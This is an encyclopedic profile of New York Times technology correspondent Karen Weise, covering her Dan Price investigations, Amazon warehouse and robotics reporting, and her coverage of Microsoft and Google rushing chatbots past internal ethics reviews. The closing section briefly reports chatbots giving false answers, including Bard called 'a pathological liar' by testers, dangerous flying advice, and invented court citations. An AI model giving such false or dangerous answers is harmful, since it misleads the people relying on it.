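# Karen Weise: career and reporting of a Seattle technology correspondent at The New York Times

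## From business magazine reporter to Seattle technology correspondent

Karen Weise is a business and technology journalist who covers Amazon and Microsoft from Seattle for The New York Times. She joined the newspaper in 2018 from Bloomberg Businessweek, where her best-known article questioned the public story of Dan Price, a Seattle chief executive. At the Times, she worked on a 2021 investigation of Amazon's warehouses, and since 2023 she has also covered the shift to artificial intelligence.

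### Early career

Weise grew up in Los Angeles, graduated cum laude from Yale, and worked briefly as a management consultant before moving into journalism. The order of her next few steps has to be pieced together because neither of the two main accounts of her early career dates them. One is *Karen Weise*, a short biography from ProPublica, the nonprofit investigative newsroom where she interned. The other is the hiring announcement by Pui-Wing Tam, then the Times's technology editor, which Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, published in full.

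Tam listed the jobs before Bloomberg as ProPublica, public radio in southern California and consulting. The list seems to run backwards in time, which fits the ProPublica biography, in which Weise came to journalism "from a business background" after Yale, so she probably worked in radio before her ProPublica internship. At some point she also took a degree at the Graduate School of Journalism of the University of California, Berkeley, where she held a scholarship for investigative reporting. It is unclear whether she worked in radio before or after Berkeley. She also did research for Frontline, the public television documentary series, and freelanced for the radio programmes Marketplace and The World and for The San Jose Mercury News.

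Weise's internship at ProPublica most likely fell around 2009 or 2010. ProPublica credits her on an interactive feature about collateralized debt obligations, the bundles of debt that Wall Street sold in slices before the 2008 financial crisis. The feature showed which bundles had bought pieces of one another. She also worked on profiles of homeowners seeking easier mortgage terms. ProPublica began publishing in 2008, and both subjects belong to the years just after the housing crash.

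At Bloomberg Businessweek in New York, she wrote about policy, consumer finance and housing. In 2014 she moved to the Pacific Northwest, and from Seattle she reported on technology for the magazine and for Bloomberg News. She also covered other subjects. *Karen Weise*, a page on Longform, a site that collected long magazine articles, lists three 2015 features under her byline. The June feature, about how Uber wins over city and state governments, reported that the company had 250 lobbyists and 29 lobbying firms in capitols around the country, a third more than Walmart. The July feature was about anonymous donations from Warren Buffett's family that had helped fund new intrauterine contraceptives, and the December feature was about Price.

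### Dan Price and the $70,000 salary

Price and his brother Lucas founded Gravity Payments, a Seattle credit card payment processor, in 2004. In April 2015 Price announced that he would raise the company's minimum salary to $70,000. The company had about 120 employees, whose pay averaged $48,000, according to Fortune's *Assault charges are dropped against CEO who gained fame for raising his* (2023), an Associated Press story. Price said he would cut his own pay from $1.1 million to $70,000 and spend 75 to 80 percent of the year's expected $2.2 million profit on the raises, according to East Idaho News' *Idaho-raised CEO Dan Price quit under pressure. This timeline shows the allegations*.

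The announcement made Dan Price famous. The Times and NBC covered it, Esquire photographed him, and he appeared on The Daily Show. In CNN Money's *15 questions with Dan Price*, he called paying people enough for a normal life "a moral imperative". By November, Inc. magazine was asking whether he was the best boss in America.

Weise met Price that autumn and has admitted she "almost wrote" the same admiring story as everyone else. Instead, for her article published in December 2015, she checked what he had been telling reporters against court records and his former wife's account.

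The court records concerned a lawsuit in which Lucas Price, who owned about a third of the company, accused his brother Dan of overpaying himself and violating Lucas's rights as a minority shareholder. Dan Price had told the media that the suit came after the raise, and he implied that Lucas was retaliating for the lost profit. Huddleston (2015), in *The CEO who set his company’s minimum wage at $70K*, also reported the suit in July as following the announcement. Weise found from the documents that the legal action had begun weeks before the announcement, according to *That 70K Minimum Wage CEO’s Story Might Have A Sketchy Side* from MTV, which had earlier published a more favorable account. Seattle Met's *Defying Gravity* (2016) reported that Price received the legal papers a month before he announced the raise.

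Accounts still differ on whether the suit or the announcement came first, probably for procedural reasons. East Idaho News dates the suit to 24 April 2015, after the announcement. Shen (2016), in *Court Rules That the ‘$70k CEO’ Is Not Overpaid in Suit Filed*, also writes that Lucas sued a few weeks after the news broke, but adds that he had signed the complaint before then. Washington State lets a plaintiff start a civil case by serving papers on the defendant and file them with the court later, so the two dates need not conflict. The earlier date is the one that matters for Weise's argument, because if Price had already received the complaint when he announced the raise, the raise did not provoke it.

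Price's motive is harder to establish. According to Seattle Met, Businessweek raised the possibility that he gave the money to his staff to undercut his brother's claims before the public heard of them. The dates are consistent with that motive, but they are also consistent with his having acted from conviction while a lawsuit happened to be pending.

The other part of the article was about Price's marriage. He had described his divorce as amicable. In October 2015 his former wife, Kristie Colón, gave a TEDx talk at the University of Kentucky in which she read from an old journal about being beaten by her husband. She did not name him, but she had been married only once. Weise reported the talk's contents before the organisers had posted any video, and she asked Price about it. He first declined to respond, saying that he respected his former wife and had no evidence that she had made such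 an allegation. Three hours later he emailed, "The events that you described never happened." He told Weiss, in *Dan Price Says Reports He Abused His Ex-Wife Are False*, that the information was "completely false".

The video never came out. Weise later reported that Ryan Pirkle, who ran Gravity's marketing, had warned the university that the talk might be defamatory, and that Pirkle said Price had told him to. Price denied telling him to, and the university said it had simply decided not to post the talk.

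After the article, Price lost a $500,000 book contract, and the Hollywood talent agency WME dropped him. In July 2016, after a three-week trial, Judge Theresa Doyle ruled that Price's brother Lucas had not shown that Price overpaid himself, and she found that the pay decisions of 2013 and 2014 had been made in good faith. The ruling settled Lucas's complaint about money but not the question of when the lawsuit began, on which Weise had contradicted Price's account.

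In 2016 the Society of American Business Editors and Writers (SABEW) gave her its prize for magazine features in Businessweek's division. The judges' comments, printed in SABEW's *21st Annual Best in Business Awards* (2016), praised her for showing how Price had written "his own origin myth one interview at a time". SABEW's press release instead emphasized the large sums he later earned from speaking fees and a book deal after casting himself as a hero for cutting his salary. Tam's announcement went further, calling the mythology of Gravity "largely illusory". Weise herself later said more carefully that the story of the pay raise had "notable holes". Her description seems better, since the employees did get their raises and the dispute was over how and why Price had given them.

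### Returning to Price in 2022

Weise returned to the subject in a Times article on 18 August 2022. Unusually for a news reporter, she wrote parts of it in the first person, because she had become part of the story. Pirkle and three others told her that after the 2015 article Price had his staff compile a dossier on people he saw as threats, among them his former wife, his brother and Weise. Price said the dossier was not his idea. The NZ Herald's syndicated version carries Weise's byline and credits the Times, but uses British spellings and converts some sums into New Zealand dollars.

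Weise argued that social media had let him bury the earlier article. With a ghostwriter's help, he had gained 775,000 Twitter followers by posting about inequality and corporate greed, and internet searches for his name turned up mostly his own accounts and flattering coverage. Weise reported that he used this fame to meet women, and that it "enabled a pattern of abuse in his personal life" and hostile behaviour at work. She drew on police reports, other documents and interviews with more than 50 people. More than a dozen women described predatory encounters with him. One of them, his former girlfriend Kacie Margis, had told police that he raped her in a Palm Springs hotel in April 2021.

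Price said that he had "never physically or sexually abused anyone" and that the women's other accusations were false. He also denied being a toxic boss. Before he resigned, he suggested nine employees for Weise to speak to, and she reported that most said they did not know him well but enjoyed working at the company. Axios' *Allegations mount against Dan Price, ex-CEO who set $70K minimum wage* (2022) and Weise's own article both report that he stepped down as chief executive the evening before publication, hours after answering the newspaper's questions.

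Weise disclosed that some of the women had come to her through Doug Forbes, a blogger who had been writing critically about Price for years. Forbes had published anonymous accounts and put several of the women in touch with one another, and members of that group then contacted Weise. People who have compared experiences are not fully independent witnesses, but Weise also interviewed women who had not come through Forbes. For the Palm Springs allegation, she had a police report and the messages Margis sent to friends within hours.

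Neither of the criminal cases reached a trial. In Seattle, prosecutors charged Price in February 2022 with misdemeanour assault and reckless driving, after a woman he had met for dinner told police that he tried to kiss her in his car and grabbed her throat. They dropped the charges in April 2023, citing problems of proof, after a defence motion described in the Associated Press story in Fortune. According to Price's lawyer, the woman had said in an interview with the defence that Price put his hand on her neck but did not grab her throat or cause her pain. That is a lawyer's summary, but it conflicts with Weise's article, which relied on what the woman had told police and texted to a friend. KREM's *Assault charges against former Gravity Payments CEO Dan Price dropped* noted that the court dismissed the case without prejudice, which left the city free to file it again.

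The California case went further, and in September 2024 a Riverside County grand jury indicted Price on one count of rape of an unconscious victim. His lawyer said in GeekWire's *Gravity Payments founder Dan Price charged with rape in California* that there was "no credible evidence" for the charge. Price never entered a plea, because the court kept postponing his arraignment, and in May 2025 the district attorney dropped the charge. Harter reports in *Rape charge dropped against former Gravity Payments CEO Dan Price* that the office said, after reviewing all the evidence, that it could not pursue the case "beyond a reasonable doubt". Margis told the court that a grand jury had believed her. Price, who had gone back to Gravity in 2024 as an adviser, has denied the accusations throughout. Because the cases were dismissed, no court has tested the women's accounts or found him guilty of anything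 Weise reported.

### The Seattle post at the Times

The Price article helped bring Weise to the Times. Tam recalled it at length in her announcement and added that Ellen Pollock, the editor of the business section, had been a top editor at Businessweek when it ran and counted it among her favourites of that year. Tam wrote that Weise would start at the end of the month. The published announcement gives no year, but 2018 fits the career of Nick Wingfield, who had covered the same beat. *Nick Wingfield*, a staff biography from the technology news site The Information, records that he spent seven years in Seattle writing about Amazon and Microsoft for the Times and has worked at the site since 2018.

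Tam began by defining Weise's beat as "Amazon, Microsoft, and two of the world's richest people," meaning Jeff Bezos and Bill Gates. She described companies with interests in entertainment, logistics, cloud computing and devices, which had changed how people live and do business. Microsoft was therefore part of the job from the first day, although most of Weise's early work was about Amazon. KCRW, a public radio station in Los Angeles that had her on to discuss technology layoffs, introduced her in *Karen Weise* as a "tech reporter covering Amazon". WBUR's *The Prime Effect*, a Boston public radio programme of July 2021 on Amazon's workforce, described her more fully as a correspondent covering "Amazon, Microsoft and the region's tech scene".

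She still appears to hold the same post, though the evidence for late 2026 is thin. Prowly's *Karen Weise*, an entry in a commercial database of journalists, gives her title as Seattle technology correspondent. It lists two recent articles, one on Amazon's earnings and one on Microsoft's. The $27.2 billion quarterly profit in the Microsoft headline is the figure the company announced in July 2025.

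## Reporting on Amazon as an employer: warehouse workers and robots

Two of Weise's articles on Amazon cover how many workers the company needs and how it treats them. In June 2021 she, Jodi Kantor and Grace Ashford reported that Amazon was going through warehouse workers so fast that some executives feared running out of people to hire. The company's problem had nearly reversed by October 2025, when she reported on internal plans to use robots to avoid hiring more than half a million people.

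### The Staten Island warehouse

"The Amazon That Customers Don't See" came from an eight-month investigation centred on JFK8, a Staten Island warehouse the size of 15 football fields where more than 5,000 people worked. It was then Amazon's only fulfillment center in New York City. The reporters interviewed nearly 200 current and former employees, from new hires at the bus stop to managers in Seattle. They also read company documents, legal filings, government records and posts from the warehouse's feedback boards. SHRM, a professional association for human resources managers, later republished the article under licence.

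Two former Amazon executives spoke on the record. David Niekerk had built the human resources operation for the warehouses and retired in 2016 after nearly 17 years. He could explain where the policies came from but had not seen them at work in the pandemic. Paul Stroup, who still called himself "an Amazon fanboy", had led the data science teams that studied warehouse workers. He had seen the policies at work in the pandemic and had only recently left for another company.

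Amazon did much of its hiring without a conversation. Applicants completed an online screening and algorithms decided whom to hire, a process some employees called "lights-out hiring". Niekerk said that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, had pushed for it because the company would need so many workers, and because he thought automated assessments were consistent and unbiased. Kevin Michelus, a 60-year-old retiree, applied after reading on a postcard that he needed no résumé or experience. He quit after 11 days, and Amazon rehired him a few days later. Weise told GeekWire, the Seattle technology news site, that an interview also shows applicants what the job is like, and that Amazon's recruits missed this.

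The mistaken firings mostly came from the system for handling leave. Early in the pandemic, Amazon let workers take unlimited unpaid time off, and almost a third of its 500,000 workers across the country stayed home. Stroup's team expected 5 to 10 percent to stay home and lose their jobs if Amazon brought workers back over a month or two, and 20 to 30 percent if it did so abruptly. Dave Clark, then head of operations, chose the abrupt return, and workers had about a week to apply for leave.

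An office in Costa Rica that already had a large backlog received 13,500 more leave requests in the last week of April 2020. Staff at another office, in India, had to type approved leaves into the attendance software by hand. When they fell behind, workers with approved leave got notices that Amazon would fire them for abandoning their jobs. Amazon fired Dan Cavagnaro this way while he was trying to return from leave, then offered him his job back after the Times asked about him. Alberto Castillo suffered extensive brain damage after catching the coronavirus, and months later Amazon emailed him about returning to the night shift. The company said that it had received more than a million leave requests in the pandemic's first year, double its forecast, and had hired 500 people to help with them.

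Niekerk said the lack of promotion was deliberate. He said that he proposed more leadership roles for hourly workers around 2014, and that Clark turned him down because Clark preferred to hire managers straight from college. JFK8 promoted 220 people in 2020, about 4 percent of its workforce and less than half of Walmart's rate. Niekerk also said Bezos thought that people who stayed too long lost their drive. Guaranteed raises stopped after three years, and Amazon offered workers thousands of dollars to resign. Amazon did not make Bezos or Clark available for interviews, so the account of Bezos's beliefs relies on Niekerk's memory, but the pay and promotion policies are consistent with it.

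The policy mattered more because hourly workers and managers differed by race. More than 60 percent of JFK8's hourly workers were Black or Latino, and more than 70 percent of its managers were white or Asian, according to internal records from 2019. The same records showed that Amazon was almost 50 percent more likely to fire Black workers there than white ones. Amazon said it could not confirm the data without knowing more about its source.

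### Turnover of 150 percent

Even before the pandemic, Amazon lost about 3 percent of its hourly workers every week, or roughly 150 percent a year. The annual rate can exceed 100 percent because the same job can come open more than once in a year. This rate implies an average stay of about eight months, though some recruits lasted only days and Castillo had been with the company for five years.

Another figure in the article allows a rough check of the 150 percent turnover rate. John Phillips, Amazon's former head of mass hiring, wrote on LinkedIn that the company hired more than 770,000 hourly workers in 2019, while its total staff grew by 150,000. That implies about 620,000 departures, which would be 150 percent of an hourly workforce of a little over 400,000. That size is plausible if Phillips was counting American workers, since Amazon had 500,000 of them the following spring.

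Stroup calculated that this required eight to ten million applicants a year, about 5 percent of the American workforce, because Amazon needed six or seven applications to get one person who turned up and did the work. In some remote towns the company had already run out of local workers and was busing people in. Weise said in the GeekWire interview that people kept describing to her "a palpable fear of running out of workers". Kelly Nantel, an Amazon spokeswoman, answered several questions about turnover by repeating that attrition was only one data point and lacked context on its own.

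### Time off task

Managers at JFK8 tracked each worker's rate, or how fast the person worked, and time off task, or the minutes the person spent not doing the assigned job. Time off task could result from a bathroom trip, a broken machine or a chat with a colleague, and the software recorded it as the worker's fault unless a manager entered a legitimate excuse. Weise said Amazon had designed the measure to find obstacles, such as a machine that kept breaking down, but that at Amazon's scale employees experienced it as surveillance.

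According to Nantel, rate and time off task together accounted for under 1 percent of Amazon's terminations in 2019. Weise accepted the figure and said that "very, very few" people lost their jobs this way. But Amazon did not give the total number of terminations, and just under 1 percent of every 100,000 would be nearly 1,000 people.

The workers did not know the figure and could not easily see their own totals. Under internal guidelines, managers were to speak only to the "top offender" in each department on each shift, but the stated aim was to make workers aware that managers were auditing them. A few firings could therefore worry workers throughout a building. Some kept minute-by-minute notes of what they did in case they had to defend themselves. A rumour spread that Amazon did not allow bathroom breaks, which Weise called a mythology that had grown out of a real fear.

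Dayana Santos was one of the few workers Amazon did fire. She had been a top performer, but one day her bus was late and her managers moved her to a different job, where someone else had taken her station. She lost time walking around the warehouse looking for another, and Amazon fired her that afternoon. When Amazon contested her unemployment benefits, a judge sided with her, noting that she had never received a warning. Weise pointed out that the rules then allowed Amazon to fire someone over a single day, so this was not one of the mistaken firings.

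In June 2021, shortly before the article appeared, Amazon said it would no longer fire anyone for one bad day and would measure time off task over a longer period. Anyone it had fired under the old rule could apply again. The reporters had been asking about Santos and the policy for months, but Amazon said it had been reconsidering the policy for just as long, so it is hard to tell how much their questions influenced the change. Amazon also had a business reason to relax the policy, because one of Stroup's teams had found in experiments that prodding workers did not raise their output enough to justify the anxiety it caused.

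### How the reporters tested the complaints

Amazon admitted some problems with firings, benefits and leave, but would not say how many people they affected. Nantel suggested that these cases, and some others in the article, were outliers. Ofori Agboka, the head of human resources for the warehouses, said "98 percent of everything's going great". Two percent of Amazon's roughly one million American employees would be 20,000 people, though he probably did not mean the number literally.

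Todd Bishop of GeekWire asked Weise whether the cases were outliers. She said she belonged to Facebook groups for Amazon workers and used them to learn which complaints were common, not to find individual examples. The reporters cut some problems, even after fact-checking them with Amazon, because they did not hear those complaints often enough. "Yes, the specific examples are singular," she said, but "thematically, the issues were common."

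This is a reasonable way to choose examples, but it doesn't show how common a problem is. People with a grievance are probably more likely to post in such groups, and the article quoted several workers who were grateful for the job or thought the monitoring was fair. The turnover figure avoids this weakness because it covers all hourly workers. More than 25 current and former employees who had dealt with the leave system also described its failures, which suggests that Cavagnaro's case was not a freak accident.

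Weise began talking to Amazon about the story around early fall 2020. She asked to interview Bezos, Clark and Beth Galetti, the company's head of human resources. In the end she got interviews with Agboka and the general manager of JFK8, and a tour of the building. Fact-checking with Amazon took many weeks. She called it "borderline epic" but was grateful for it because it drew more information and context from the company.

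The work won the 2021 explanatory prize for large newsrooms from SABEW, the business editors' society that had earlier honoured Weise's article on Dan Price. *2021 Best in Business Awards Honorees* (SABEW, 2022) lists the entry as "The Amazon Workplace", by Kantor, Weise, Ashford and their colleague David Streitfeld. The judges, quoted in SABEW's *2021 Best in Business Honorees*, praised its "penetrating reporting" and spoke of the company's "callousness" towards frontline workers. The article was more restrained, and much of what it described was software failing at a scale the company had not prepared for.

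It also followed Derrick Palmer and Chris Smalls, two JFK8 workers who were collecting signatures for a union. The Hillman Foundation (2022), which gives prizes for journalism about working people, noted that the union had won at the warehouse by April 2022.

### The plan to avoid 600,000 hires

By 2025 Amazon's American workforce had more than tripled since 2018, to almost 1.2 million, and the company was looking for ways to stop it growing. Weise (2025) drew on interviews and internal strategy documents for *Amazon plans to replace more than half a million jobs with robots*, published in the Times on 21 October. She reported that Amazon's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, which would save about 30 cents on each item the company picked, packed and delivered.

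The larger number came from a 2024 presentation to Amazon's board. Executives hoped to keep the American workforce from growing even though they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033, which would eliminate the need for more than 600,000 hires. The robotics team also had an "ultimate goal" of automating 75 percent of operations. Some coverage, including a GeekWire article, attached the 2033 date to this goal too, but Weise's report gives no date for it.

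All of these are avoided hires. If Amazon has 1.2 million American employees and would otherwise need 1.8 million, it can avoid 600,000 hires without laying anyone off. The word "replace" in the headline obscures this, as did some of the reaction. A week later Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Bezos about the report and repeated that Amazon planned to replace over half a million jobs (Sanders, 2025, *Letter to Bezos*). Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies automation, told Weise that if the plans worked Amazon would become "a net job destroyer". His claim goes further than the projection for 2033, in which the company's own headcount stays about level.

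The warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, is the model for the plan. It opened in 2024 with 1,000 robots. Once an item is in its package, a person barely touches it again. According to the documents, Amazon employed a quarter fewer people there in the first year than it would have without automation, and expected the gap to reach about half in 2026. The site had about 2,000 employees, which implies that a conventional warehouse would have needed nearly 2,700. More than 160 of the employees were robotics technicians, who earned at least $24.45 an hour, while regular hourly pay started at $19.50.

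Weise visited the building, and in an NPR interview that WEKU published as *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs* (2025), she said that large parts of it had almost no people. Other parts were still full of workers doing tasks that robots could not yet do efficiently or consistently.

Amazon planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027, starting with a new warehouse in Virginia Beach. When the state announced that project in 2023, the governor said it would bring about 1,000 full-time jobs, according to Gizmodo. A new robotic warehouse can bring jobs to a town while employing far fewer people than an older design would have.

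The existing warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, had about 4,000 workers. An internal analysis projected that after its conversion it would handle 10 percent more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people, though Amazon said the final number could change. The company planned to shrink the workforce there through attrition rather than layoffs, according to a fuller text of the article on an academic's blog, apicciano's *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*.

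Here the turnover described in the 2021 investigation helps Amazon. At 3 percent a week, a warehouse of 4,000 loses about 120 people a week, so Amazon could shed 1,200 jobs in about ten or eleven weeks by not replacing those who left. The current rate at Stone Mountain may be lower, but even at half that rate it would take less than six months. In 2021 the same turnover forced Amazon to find millions of applicants a year.

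The people who lose out in this case are mostly would-be applicants. Weise found a 28-year-old man near Stone Mountain who had passed the first screening for a job but could not get a final appointment. He had not seen an opening there for five months. He used a computer tool to refresh the hiring page every 10 seconds, and he did not know about the plan to shrink the workforce.

In 2025, Weise attributed the push for robots mainly to cost. Online orders surged in the pandemic, Amazon hired enormous numbers of people to handle them, and Andy Jassy, who succeeded Bezos as chief executive in 2021, then pushed to cut costs. When the automation team presented its plans in March 2024, the directors pressed it to do more with less. By the fall, the team had reduced the plan's cost to under $10 billion and raised the expected savings for 2025 to 2027 to $12.6 billion. Needing fewer recruits would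 also give Amazon less reason to fear running out of workers, but neither article shows that this fear caused the push for robots.

### Amazon's objection

Amazon said the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. Nantel told Blaze News that thousands of documents circulate in the company with "varying degrees of accuracy and timeliness", and that these appeared to reflect the view of just one team. She also told the Times that Amazon would hire 250,000 people for the coming holiday season, but the company declined to say how many of those jobs would be permanent. Udit Madan, who ran worldwide operations, said that Amazon had long used savings from automation to create other jobs, for example at new delivery depots in rural areas.

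When NPR's host objected that the documents might be only one team's opinion, Weise answered that some of them were presentations to the board, and that the board had responded, "Do this. Do more." That is a good answer, but it does not make the numbers reliable. A robotics team that wants a budget has a reason to promise large savings, and the board's encouragement did not commit anyone to a headcount in 2033. Madan is also partly right, since jobs no longer needed in one kind of building can reappear in another. But the 2033 projection covered the whole American workforce, so new jobs at the depots would not by themselves contradict it.

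Fortune (2025) asked Tye Brady, Amazon's chief technologist for robotics, whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees would need fewer as robots arrived. "Not less," he said, because more robots would mean more orders, more errors for people to fix and more machines to maintain. Amazon's internal analysis for Stone Mountain projected fewer employees there, although the company told Weise that some other converted warehouses would gain employees.

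### The warehouses and robots through 2026

The day after Weise's article, Amazon announced Blue Jay, a robotic system of several coordinated arms, on its website in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). In February 2026, Amazon added a note to the page saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology. Vimal (2026) reported in *Amazon cuts jobs in robotics division amid cost reductions* that the company cut jobs in that division in March 2026. Dropping Blue Jay does not end the plan for 40 warehouses, but it is a reason to doubt that the savings will arrive on schedule.

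The robotics cuts belong to a series of corporate layoffs in which people lost existing jobs. They are separate from the 600,000 warehouse positions in Weise's report, which Amazon may never create. Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in late 2025, and Vimal counted another 16,000 in January 2026. *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (James, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that the company was eliminating hundreds more roles in retail and human resources.

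Robots have not led to mass redundancies in Amazon's warehouses. Stenlund (2026), in *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*, summarised a Business Insider visit to a site in Tracy, California, where hundreds of robots move goods and sort packages. The work there had shifted towards monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting, and Amazon still needed its staff.

Robots also seem to change how workers get hurt. A 2025 study in *ILR Review* found 40 percent fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but 77 percent more minor injuries of the kind caused by repetitive movement. The figures appear in 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the technology site Ars Technica.

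The same summary puts Amazon's robots at more than a million and its workforce at more than 1.5 million worldwide, the latter figure from the company's 2025 annual report. Amazon added 500,000 employees in 2020 alone and ended that year with nearly 1.3 million, so growth has since slowed sharply. The slowdown fits the plan Weise described, but the end of the pandemic boom and the corporate layoffs would also have contributed. The average number of employees per Amazon facility fell to about 670 in 2024, the lowest in 16 years, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited in Entrepreneur's *Amazon Now Employs Nearly as Many Robots as People in Its Warehouses*. Robots may have contributed to that drop, but opening many small delivery depots would lower the average even without them.

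Avoided hires are hard to confirm from outside because they depend on how many people Amazon would have needed without the machines, and only the company has good estimates of that. Even a hiring boom would not show whether Amazon had avoided hires. In October 2026 Amazon announced its largest Christmas recruitment yet (Hale, 2026, *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers*). The documents Weise saw had projected that Stone Mountain, once converted, would rely more on temporary workers than on full-time staff.

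## Reporting on the chatbot race at Microsoft and Google

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made Microsoft as pressing a subject for Weise as Amazon had been. ChatGPT, a chatbot from the San Francisco company OpenAI, is an example of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In January 2023 it announced a further "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment", according to an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat (2023).

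Two weeks later, on 7 February, Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built in. The chatbot ran on a more advanced OpenAI model than ChatGPT did, the Los Angeles Times (2023) reported from the launch in Redmond, outside Seattle. GeekWire quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying, "A race starts today." Google released its own chatbot, Bard, to some users six weeks later.

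Microsoft was interested in AI before the public was. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), an analysis of how AI companies reached their current positions, treats the 2019 deal as decisive and the 2023 investment as confirmation of it. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for programmers, already had more than a million users when ChatGPT appeared.

### Speed over caution

In April 2023 the Times published "In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of the ways AI could cause disasters, cites the article and credits it to Nico Grant and Karen Weise. Grant and Weise drew on 15 current and former employees and on internal documents. They argued that ChatGPT's surprising success had made both companies more willing to take risks with ethical guidelines they had built up over years. The details below come from a reprint in Communications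 Today.

Warnings at Microsoft began around May 2022, when ethicists and other employees wrote that the company was planning a chatbot based on technology that could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken people's critical thinking and erode the shared facts on which society depends. Five current and former employees said the company did not consistently enforce its responsible AI guidelines. Natasha Crampton, whose office had developed the guidelines, responded that six years of work on ethics had allowed Microsoft to "move nimbly and thoughtfully".

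Three people said that ethics experts working on the chatbot could not find out what data OpenAI had used to build its systems. Crampton said that key people had access to the training data. Both statements can be true if the ethics experts were not among the key people. Some employees had also argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes got facts wrong. Crampton replied that Microsoft had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to Bing's search results.

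The best-known charge concerned Ethics and Society, a group that trained and advised product leaders. It had been one of Microsoft's largest technology ethics teams, but in October 2022 the company moved most of its members to other groups. The few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team. After the launch, they recorded worries that people might depend on the chatbot too much, believe its errors or mistake it for a human. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March 2023, as the newsletter Platformer first reported.

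Crampton said that hundreds of employees were still working on ethics. That fairly answers anyone who thought Microsoft had abandoned the work, but ethics staff inside a product team may find it harder to hold back that team's product. Platformer had also obtained audio of the October meeting. Axios' *Microsoft, Google race to bring generative AI to the office* (2023) reports that in the recording John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, said the pressure from Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high". Two months later, in an email that Grant and Weise quoted, Montgomery told the remaining members that their work was still vital.

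### The Schillace email

The most widely repeated quotation came from Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive. In an internal email in March 2023, he called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about "things that can be fixed later". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* repeated the quotation as an example of competition taking priority over safety.

Schillace also published a letter, *Fast versus Right*, in his own newsletter, with wording that matches the quoted email almost exactly. In the letter, the quoted sentence continues with "if that causes problems that can't." He wrote that the first to release a new kind of product is "often" the long-term winner, but Grant and Weise's paraphrase has no "often". If the email had the same text, the Times made it sound more reckless than it was.

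The missing words would not have reassured the ethics team, though. Schillace's example of something a company can fix later was a minor detail of syntax, and his example of something it cannot fix was lost "ecosystem momentum", meaning that users and developers have settled on a rival. Neither example involves harm to the public. By his own rule, if a chatbot did lasting damage to public trust in facts, that would have been a good reason to wait.

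His prediction about winners has not proved especially accurate. Axios' *Microsoft's need for AI speed* (2025) reported that critics thought Microsoft had not taken full advantage of the moment despite its early start with OpenAI. Jay Parikh, who was leading its core AI work, still told Axios that "it's all about speed."

### The altered review of Bard

Google had a longer record of holding chatbots back. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three people who knew of the process. It had also stopped its researchers from publishing critical papers. One researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, had used mathematical theorems to argue that the biggest models were more vulnerable to attack and presented unusual privacy risks. He published through the École Polytechnique in France instead, and resigned from Google in 2023, giving "research censorship" as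 one reason.

After ChatGPT came out, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told a council of research and safety executives to fast-track AI projects. Grant and Weise learned this from a recording in which Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, described the meeting to her staff. She also said some of the executives had promised to maintain safety standards.

In March 2023, two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended that Google block the release of Bard. Two people familiar with the process said that Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to release Bard because it was an experiment, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks to the document.

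In her reply, Gennai explained why a recommendation did not belong in the review but did not deny removing one. The accounts conflict on the second part of the charge, about severity, and only comparing the two versions of the review could settle it. Google said it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of the internal debates.

Other reporters found similar pressure. In January The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) carried interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta, who described demands to move faster after ChatGPT. Two weeks after Grant and Weise's article, Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) cited 18 sources and screenshots of employees' internal comments on Bard. One tester had called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. OpenAI's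 *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had also listed a race that lowers safety standards among the company's concerns, and forecasters OpenAI recruited predicted that delaying the model by another six months would reduce this risk.

### Company decisions and actual harm

The article's main explanation fits Google better than Microsoft. Walker's meeting and the decision to launch Bard both came after ChatGPT's release. But Nadella had begun pushing every Microsoft product team to adopt AI in the summer of 2022, and the breakup of Ethics and Society started in October. ChatGPT's success cannot have caused either, though it may have led Microsoft to speed up a plan it already had.

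The evidence about what the companies decided is strong. Grant and Weise saw Schillace's email and reviewed the recording of Gennai, and the companies mostly disputed what the events meant, not whether they happened. The employees' fears about the public, however, were predictions. The reporters did not measure how many people Bing or Bard misled, and their 15 sources could not have told them. People who talk to a reporter about a warning their employer overrode are also more likely than their colleagues to think the warning was right.

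Other chatbots later caused harm. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) recounts that Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, with legal consequences for the airline, and that invented citations appeared in court filings. These cases support the reviewers' worry about false answers but offer little evidence about the flood of disinformation that Microsoft's ethicists had predicted.

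Outsiders still can't easily tell how Microsoft's remaining ethics staff fared. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored Microsoft on its public record. It credited the company with creating a responsible AI council and releasing safety tools, but found no evidence that the company had empowered its trust and safety team.

### When chatbots make things up

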